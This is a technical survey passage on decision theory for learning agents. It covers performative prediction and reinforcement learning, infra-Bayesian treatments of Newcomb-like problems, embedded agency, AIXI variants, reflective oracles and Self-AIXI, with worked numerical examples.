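$$J(p,q)=1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000\,(1-p).$$

The choice term is −1,000 and the response term is +1,000,000, so the true gradient is 999,000.

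The usual gradient estimate multiplies the reward of a sampled action $a$ by $\nabla\log\pi(a)$. On average this gives $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a)\,r(a,\pi)$, which is the choice term alone. In Newcomb's problem this term is negative, so the learner keeps lowering $p$. More samples don't help, because data from a single policy don't show how the response would change under another.

Leaving out the response term isn't always harmful. In the version of Death in Damascus where each action pays $1-\pi(a)$, both terms of the gradient equal $1-2p$, so the estimate without the response term is half the true gradient and still leads to the best policy, $p=½$.

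### Predictions that change what they predict

The same problem arises when a model only makes predictions. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. The model with parameters $\theta$ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on $\mathcal D(\theta)$.

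In one example, a coin's bias depends on a feature $X$, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction. The model predicts heads with probability $½+\theta X$. If the true probability is $½+0.2X+0.2\,\theta X$, a stable model must satisfy $\theta=0.2+0.2\,\theta$, so $\theta=0.25$. When $X=1$, it correctly predicts a 75 percent chance of heads. The optimal model has $\theta=⅓$. For the same $X$, it predicts 83 percent when the true probability is 77 percent, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

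*Retraining* means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. Starting from $\theta=0$, it gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. The minimum of a strongly curved loss moves little when the data shift, so each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together.

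Retraining may not converge if any of these conditions fails. For example, let the loss be $y\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the data be $y=\varepsilon\theta$. This loss has no curvature. The best model is −1 after any positive $\theta$ and 1 after any negative one, so retraining alternates between them forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak and the loss is strongly curved, so ignoring the response term does little harm in that case. Newcomb's problem is far from that case, because the prediction affects the payoff a thousand times as much as the action does.

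### Stability by mixing models

Many real environments respond discontinuously to a model's predictions. For example, schools may offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can determine whether a student gets help. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction $\theta\leq½$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. No single model is stable, and retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games.

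Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by drawing a model at random from a mixture. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using the mixture. In the example, an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 is nearly stable. Each outcome occurs half the time, and the mixture's average loss is about 0.255, while the best fixed model has a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

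They prove that a learner can always find such mixtures, whatever the response, using a *no-regret* algorithm. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data, and a no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards 0. If the learner deploys models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and then mixes them equally, the mixture's distance from stability equals the average regret, apart from sampling noise. The proof needs no assumption about the response because the comparison uses data that the learner's own models produced.

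*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the conditions that made retraining converge in the older results.

A stable mixture can still be very bad. In Newcomb's problem, switching from a mixture that one-boxes with average probability $\bar p$ to always two-boxing would gain $1{,}000\,\bar p$ dollars if the predictions were held fixed. This gain is zero only when $\bar p = 0$, so the only stable mixture is the ratifiable policy of always two-boxing, which has the lowest value of any policy.

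### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov decision processes (MDPs) whose rewards and transitions respond to the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the MDP that results from deploying it.

A stable policy is almost the same as a strongly ratifiable one, except that a ratifiable policy must choose a best action in every state, while a stable one only needs the highest value from the starting distribution and so may choose badly in states it never reaches. Mandal and colleagues contend that the model of Bell and colleagues has no equilibrium because its rewards and transitions don't depend deterministically on the policy. This seems to be a misreading, because although the outcomes are random, their probabilities are a fixed function of the policy, and a ratifiable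 policy is an equilibrium in the same sense as a stable one.

Their one-state example shows that stable and optimal policies can differ. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $½-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $½+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Action $b$ is better for any $\theta>0$, so the only stable policy is always to play $b$, which gives a reward of ½. The optimal policy plays $a$ a quarter of the time and has an average reward of $½+\varepsilon/8$. At the stable policy, the choice term is 0 but the response term is $\varepsilon$, so a small increase in $\theta$ would raise the average reward. At the optimal policy, the choice term is $-\varepsilon/2$ and the response term is $+\varepsilon/2$, so they cancel.

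The main theorem concerns retraining with a penalty. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Mandal and colleagues subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum d(s,a)^2$ from the total reward, which discourages the agent from concentrating its visits on a few states and actions. Without the penalty, a tiny change in the rewards can switch the optimal action. With it, the best response changes gradually. With $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

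$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to changes in $d$, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor.

Even with only 4 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.001, this condition requires $\lambda$ to exceed 21,000. If there are two actions and rewards are at most 1, the total reward is at most 10, but the penalty is at least 130,000. The agent would mostly spread its visits evenly and hardly pursue reward.

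The simulations suggest that much smaller penalties can be enough. In a grid world, one agent steers towards a goal while others can override its moves by majority vote. The others respond to its policy through a softmax rule, with a parameter $\beta$ that controls how abruptly they do so. With $\lambda=1$, retraining failed to converge at $\beta=200$, where the response was too abrupt. At $\beta=10$, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ grew. Taking one gradient step per round also worked with small steps but diverged with large ones.

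Mandal and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the performatively optimal one as the sensitivities go to 0. The learner doesn't need to know the rule behind the response, but it has to observe the new rewards and transitions after each deployment. If it learns them from samples, the deployed policy must visit the states and actions that the next policy will need. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to linear MDPs, which can have many more states.

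Mixing policies helps less here than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have a higher average value in the environments that the mixture's members bring about. Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the deployed policy visits the state where it occurs. A single policy is locally stable if the choice term offers no improvement.

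Suppose an agent can stop and get a reward of 0.1, or continue to a state where one action gives 1 and another gives 0. A policy that stops, but would choose the action that gives 0 if it continued, is locally stable. Changing only the first choice would lower the reward to 0, and changing only the second would have no effect because the agent never reaches that state. Changing both would raise the reward to 1, so the policy is not globally stable.

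Mandal proves that an algorithm which gradually shifts probability towards better actions in each state reaches local stability however the environment responds to the policy. But he also constructs a problem with responsive transitions in which every mixture of policies stays a fixed distance from global stability. If policies can change the transitions by at most $\varepsilon_P$, a learner can get close to global stability, even if the transitions jump within that range and rewards respond arbitrarily. However, a learner that observes only its own trajectories cannot, in general, reduce the remaining gap below the order of $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$.

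### Estimating the whole gradient

A learner can include the response term by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their values after the environment has responded to each. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) builds an algorithm on this idea and gives the first proof of convergence to a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time.

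In Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner tries $p=0.49$ and $p=0.51$. These policies have values of \$490,510 and \$510,490. The difference of \$19,980, divided by 0.02, gives the correct gradient of 999,000. However, each payoff is close to either 0 or a million dollars, so the learner needs about 5,000 rounds with each policy before the difference is twice its standard error.

The comparison also requires the environment to respond during the trial. If other drivers take months to notice that a car has become more careful, a short trial mostly measures the choice term.

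Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. They also add a bonus for randomness to the objective, and the bonus must be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Under these conditions, any policy that can't be improved by following the full gradient is optimal for the objective with the bonus. In their experiments, the algorithm found better policies than retraining did.

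Without such a bonus, the full gradient can lead to a poor policy. Consider again the agent that sees L or R and gets 1 for playing B after both, ½ for playing A after both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the environment samples its answer to each observation separately, and let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be its probabilities of B. Then

$$V=p_Lp_R+½(1-p_L)(1-p_R).$$

If the agent always plays A, slightly raising either probability lowers the agent's value, so it stays at ½ although a value of 1 is available. A large enough bonus for randomness would remove this obstacle but would also change the agent's objective.

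### Beliefs as sets of environments

All the methods so far learn from the response after deploying a policy. An agent with a hypothesis about the response can plan for it in advance. Bayesian agents do this by assigning probabilities to environments, but their usual guarantees require the true environment to be among those they consider. This requirement is hard to meet if the environment contains a simulation of the agent or other systems at least as complex as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for such cases. AXRP's podcast interview with Kosoy (2021) describes it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents that can't represent their exact environment, or whose environment can simulate what they will do.

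An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of environments. It can specify one property of the world, such as that every tenth reward is 1, and leave everything else open. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the policy with the highest score. If the true environment has the specified property, the agent's expected reward is at least that score.

The post *belief functions and decision theory* shows how to express a policy-dependent environment in this form. For each deterministic policy $\rho$, it starts with the ordinary environment $\mu_\rho$ from the earlier list, in which the prediction is $\rho$. It then modifies $\mu_\rho$ so that if the agent ever acts differently from $\rho$, it receives a special observation called *Nirvana*, which ends the interaction and counts as infinite reward. The hypothesis is the set of these modified environments.

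In Newcomb's problem there are two.

| Agent's choice | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | \$1,000,000 | Infinite | \$1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

A false prediction gives infinite reward, so it is never the worst case. Each policy therefore gets the value it would have with a correct predictor, and the agent one-boxes. The infinite reward only serves to remove false predictions from the comparison, and nobody has to believe that such rewards exist.

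The restriction to deterministic policies is essential. An agent that chose its action by tossing a coin would make either prediction wrong half the time, so its worst-case value would be infinite.

The device also works only if the agent reaches the situation that the prediction is about. In the transparent version, suppose the agent would take only box B if it were full, but both boxes if B were empty. In one environment in the set, the prediction is that the agent always takes both, so B is left empty. The agent then takes both boxes and gets \$1,000. It never sees B full, so it never falsifies the prediction. Its worst case is \$1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both, so comparing worst cases doesn't distinguish the two agents.

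The post fixes this by allowing Nirvana to have a probability that is greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number, so a false prediction about an unreached situation also counts as infinitely good. An ordinary positive probability of reaching the situation works too. If the predictor fills B by mistake 1 percent of the time when it expects the agent to take both, the agent falsifies the prediction with probability 0.01, and the expected reward is still infinite. A finite reward would have to be about \$99.9 million to keep the false prediction from being the worst case. The post therefore warns that a finite reward works only if the predicted situations are not too unlikely or too far in the future.

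### Contradictions and ruled-out branches

A more recent version, *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. Every outcome has a loss between 0 and 1, and a history in which the agent contradicts the prediction gets probability 0. The missing probability means a logical contradiction, whereas in the theory of semimeasures it could mean that the interaction ends. Missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts as a perfect outcome and is usually not the worst case.

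The post applies this to a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost \$1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding \$1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An owner who would pay loses \$10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses \$10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as does an agent that uses causal decision theory.

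Neither standard theory finds the policy with the highest value in *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for \$100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns \$4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying appears only to lose the agent \$100.

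Infra-Bayesian agents pay because they keep track of branches that an observation has ruled out. In place of an ordinary probability distribution they use a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, which gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b.$$

When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds their expected reward to $b$. After heads, in the environment that predicts payment, $b$ is half of \$10,000, or \$5,000. Paying there has a value of $5{,}000-½\cdot100=4{,}950$. Refusing has a value of 0 in the environment that predicts refusal. Since false predictions don't count, the agent compares 4,950 with 0 and pays. A Bayesian update would discard the \$5,000 and compare −100 with 0.

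These methods all require a hypothesis that specifies how the environment responds to each policy. Learning can still help when a problem repeats. If one of an agent's hypotheses is the correct set, the agent can achieve low regret in the repeated Newcomb's problem only by converging to one-boxing. But someone has to supply that set, and it becomes enormous when there are many possible policies.

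### An implementation from 2026

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$ that can determine a worst case, and compares a list of candidate policies at every step. With a single pair, its choices and regret matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four two-armed bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

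The Newcomb result mentioned earlier came from a limited test, because any planner that calculated the value of each policy from the same information would have made the same choice. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's rule, so it had nothing to learn. Its beliefs could also depend directly on the policy it was evaluating, so it didn't need infinite rewards for false predictions.

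Another experiment used two arms that each gave a reward of 1 with a probability that could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of those combinations favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first gave more reward for a long time, because an adversary could later lower the first arm's probability.

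The most informative test involves a possible catastrophe. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

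| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only against a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. The figures are consistent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. In that case, a Bayesian who knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm whenever the chance of a risky world was above 4 percent. The Bayesian's prior was 1 percent, just below that threshold, so a moderately cautious Bayesian would probably have avoided most of the damage too.

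Caution led to high regret when the environment was usually safe. The median regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. Once the agent had learned which arm gave more reward, it deliberately chose the other.

Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They have not yet extended the agent to multi-step problems or large sets of hypotheses.

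## Agents computed inside their environment

An extended environment can simulate the agent but can't change it. The agent is a fixed function $\pi$ that affects the world only through its actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that real agents are parts of the world they act on. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve.

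Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like Emmy. These agents have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Extended environments capture one consequence of these features, that the world may contain copies or predictions of the agent. They leave out the rest because $\pi$ has fixed input and output channels, no size and no parts.

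The difference matters even for a trivial choice. In the recursion, an environment returns a percept for every action, so it determines what would follow action B even if the agent always plays A. Emmy has no such function. Her choice is a fact about the world, and if she can deduce that she will play A, supposing she plays B contradicts what she knows. Conditional probabilities don't help, because the probability of an outcome given B is then $0/0$.

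Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong when an agent can take either \$5 or \$10. The agent knows its own code and searches for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to more money than taking the \$10. It takes the \$5 if it finds such a proof and the \$10 otherwise. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0".

Suppose $S$ is provable. The agent then finds a proof and takes the \$5. The first half of $S$ is true because the agent gets \$5, and the second half is true because in logic any conditional with a false condition is true. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and the agent's proof system can verify this argument. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why the two FairBots cooperate, $S$ is provable, so the agent takes the \$5 if it has enough time to search.

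Leaving the agent slightly unsure what it will do doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. In *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would then be malfunctioning, so it always goes left. Deliberate random exploration gives the agent real data, but only about the consequences of unpredictable actions. The same action can have different consequences when it is part of the agent's normal policy, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem.

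### AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their model of Alexei. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every program $q$ that could be computing it and gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. In this theory the agent moves first. If the interaction lasts $m$ turns, AIXI's action on turn $k$ is

$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\dots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,y_1\dots y_m)=x_1\dots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

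where $U$ is a universal machine and $r_i$ is the reward in $x_i$. The sum on the right adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions $y_1\dots y_m$ with the percepts $x_1\dots x_m$. The rest of the formula plans backwards from the last turn, choosing the best action after each possible history.

For example, suppose two turns remain and only two programs fit the history so far. One is 2 bits long and gives reward 1 for A. The other is 3 bits long and gives reward 1 for B. Both give 0 otherwise. If AIXI plays A first, it learns which program is right and gets a total of 2 under the first program and 1 under the second. This scores $0.25\cdot 2+0.125\cdot 1=0.625$. Playing B first scores $0.25\cdot 1+0.125\cdot 2=0.5$, so AIXI plays A.

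*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. AIXI fails as a model of Emmy because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

### One distribution over actions and percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own picture of the world is to let the same hypotheses explain both its percepts and its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people had usually assumed this would fail without proving it. They define two maps. The first, $\mathrm{dual}(\mu,\pi)$, combines an environment and an agent into a distribution over histories by the product formula from earlier. The second turns a joint distribution $\nu$ into an environment by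 keeping only its predictions of percepts. With $h_i$ for the history before turn $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{env}(\nu)(x_1\dots x_t\,\Vert\,y_1\dots y_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(x_i\mid h_iy_i).$$

Applying the first map and then the second gives back $\mu$ on every history that $\pi$ can produce. But the second map behaves differently when $\nu$ is a mixture. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about a single turn.

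| Hypothesis | Probability that the agent plays A | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | Always 1 |
| Second | 0.1 | Always 0 |

Under both hypotheses, the action has no effect on the reward. Yet in the mixture, the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, because playing A is evidence for the first hypothesis. If beliefs about the agent and the environment were independent of each other, the probability would be ½ for both actions.

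Wyeth and Hutter start from the *universal distribution* $\xi_U$, a mixture of all sequence semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution Hutter defines by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording how its output begins. *Joint AIXI* is the agent that plans optimally for the environment $\xi^U=\mathrm{env}(\xi_U)$.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its actions may not follow any of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simple test environment, actions and rewards are 0 or 1, and each reward equals the action just taken.

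AIXI's usual mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are. It gives the environment some fixed weight $c$, and the environment predicts every reward with certainty, so the mixture's probability for the whole series of rewards never falls below $c$. If $c=0.01$, the mixture can give the next reward a probability of ½ or less at most six times. This guarantee doesn't hold for Joint AIXI, because its hypotheses also lose weight when they predict the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some action sequences, all of them uncomputable, the probability that $\xi^U$ gives to the correct rewards tends to 0.

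Rescaling the predictions by Solomonoff normalisation repairs this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in any deterministic computable environment that keeps sending percepts, whatever the actions. Rescaling preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible rewards, so in the copying environment the wrong reward's probability must have tended to 0 even before normalisation. The correct reward's probability stayed below 1 because joint AIXI's semimeasure kept giving substantial probability to there being no further percept.

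The repair probably doesn't extend to random environments, though Wyeth and Hutter leave this open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful action sequences itself, so it might behave well in practice even without normalisation. Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee fast learning, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture does have such guarantees.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another construction that seems promising. We can extract an environment from each joint hypothesis and then mix these environments, instead of mixing the hypotheses first and extracting one environment from the mixture. Only percepts now change the weights. The new mixture gives any series of percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's usual mixture gives it, so it learns the copying environment whatever the actions. In the example with two hypotheses, both actions now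 give a reward of 1 with probability ½. However, the 50–50 mixture of those hypotheses is also on the full list as a single hypothesis, and actions still count as evidence in the environment extracted from it. Wyeth and Hutter describe this construction as giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, while updating the weights in the causal way.

### Actions as evidence

Joint AIXI is an evidential reasoner, as it favours actions that would be good news about which hypothesis is true. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, had already worked out what such reasoning involves when an agent acts many times. They give the environment a hidden state $s$ that can influence both the agent's action $y$ and the percept $x$. For a single choice, the two theories predict the percept as follows:

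$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid y)\,P(x\mid s,y),\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s,y).$$

Evidential and causal agents disagree only about whether the action should change the agent's beliefs about $s$. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the opaque box, and the evidential agent does better. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with the *toxoplasmosis problem*, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but people who have the parasite are more likely to pet one.

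Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80 percent of those with it and 20 percent of those without it pet the kitten. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. The causal agent expects $1-5=-4$ from petting and −5 from not petting, so it pets the kitten. The evidential agent expects $1-8=-7$ from petting and −2 from not petting, so it doesn't pet the kitten, even though petting is harmless.

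The agent's model must give every action a positive probability, since otherwise the evidential formula would again involve $0/0$. The model therefore gives positive probability even to actions that the agent's deterministic policy would not take. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because they are interested in errors of planning, not of modelling.

Evidential theory has two versions when the agent acts over several turns. An *action-evidential* agent updates its beliefs about $s$ only on its next action, while a *policy-evidential* agent also updates on what it would do later. For causal theory the two versions coincide, because setting later actions from outside gives no evidence about earlier percepts. Everitt and colleagues implemented all three theories and ran them on five problems.

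| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

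The contract costs \$300,000 and obliges the agent to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract makes one-boxing the better choice and the predictor will foresee this. It ends up with about \$700,000 instead of about \$1,000. When agents can look into the opaque box, evidential agents refuse to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside.

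The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The policy-evidential agent infers that it is healthy from the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, so it skips the test. The action-evidential agent doesn't make this inference before it meets a kitten. Joint AIXI is action-evidential because its prediction of the next percept doesn't depend on its later actions.

The causal theory has a different weakness, which is that its advice depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts into the hidden state. We can describe the toxoplasmosis problem without a hidden state by saying that 80 percent of those who pet the kitten then suffer from the parasite and 20 percent of the others do. All observable probabilities stay the same, so the evidential agents don't change their behaviour, but the causal agent now refuses to pet the kitten too. Everitt and colleagues know of no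 general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

If decision theories are judged by how much utility their agents get, neither causal nor evidential decision theory wins. Causal agents lose money in Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents miss the utility of petting the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem. Neither theory fully models an agent inside its world, either. If an agent plays against a copy of its own code, logic guarantees that both take the same action, but a causal graph can't represent that logical link.

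### Reflective oracles

An agent inside the world also has to predict other agents that are predicting it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the first plays heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither finishes.

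Their solution is an *oracle*, a device outside ordinary computation that programs can query. A query supplies a program $M$ and a number $p$ to find out whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ may use the same oracle. A *reflective* oracle answers 1 if the probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

The last clause removes the circularity. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above ½, then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would always answer 0 and the program would always return 1. The only consistent value is exactly ½, where the oracle can answer at random. If the program uses a threshold of 0.3 instead,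 the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that the program returns 1 with probability 0.3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently at once. They then build agents that choose between actions 0 and 1 with a single question. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper program returns 1 with probability

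$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2},$$

and the agent asks whether this exceeds ½. If $u_0=1$ and $u_1=0.75$, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0, which is the better one. The helper can run a world that contains other agents of the same kind, because each of them only asks one question and then stops.

When such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to make both players choose heads half the time. The players don't have to be listed separately, since each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of the world. But the designer still has to supply a program that computes what would happen after each action, and the agents compare actions by their causal effects. Reflective oracles therefore let agents predict one another, but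 they don't solve the problem of the \$5 and the \$10.

A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives their actual strategies positive probability, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors are over that class. The class of computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable.

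*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. If a program may run forever, the oracle reassigns the probability that it never stops to actual outputs. For example, if a program returns 0 and 1 with probability ¼ each and otherwise never stops, the oracle treats the probability of 0 as a fixed number between ¼ and ¾. A program can narrow down this number by repeated halving, and ten questions to the oracle leave an interval about 0.001 wide.

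Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. In an unknown game, each player uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs and acting optimally for that environment for a while. If the game is computable, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then tends to 1.

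These strategies are not computable, but they can be approximated. The existence proof of 2015 gave no way to construct an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, showed that one such oracle is *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value for each answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess.

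A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can include worlds with other such agents among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so there's no reason to treat its own actions as adversarial. No one has shown AIXI itself to be as close to computable. They see the agent's unlimited computing power as its main limitation, because it leaves unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

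### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI plans by searching for its best action at every future turn. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces this search with a prediction of its own actions. It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments and a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that might be its own. It estimates the value of each action, assuming it will then act as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It optimises only the next step, but it can improve over time because it learns from its own improved behaviour.

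The self-model affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0.6, or continue to a second choice where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. If AIXI knows these rewards, it continues and gets 1. If Self-AIXI expects to pick the right action only half the time, it values continuing at 0.5 and stops. It then gets no evidence about how it would act at the second choice, and might keep stopping if the situation recurred.

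Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as an optimal agent, but according to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, their proof relies on unjustified assumptions. The paper instead makes the agent ε-greedy, so that it sometimes acts at random. This agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, without those assumptions. In the example, random actions would sometimes take the agent to the second choice, where it would see that it usually picks the better action.

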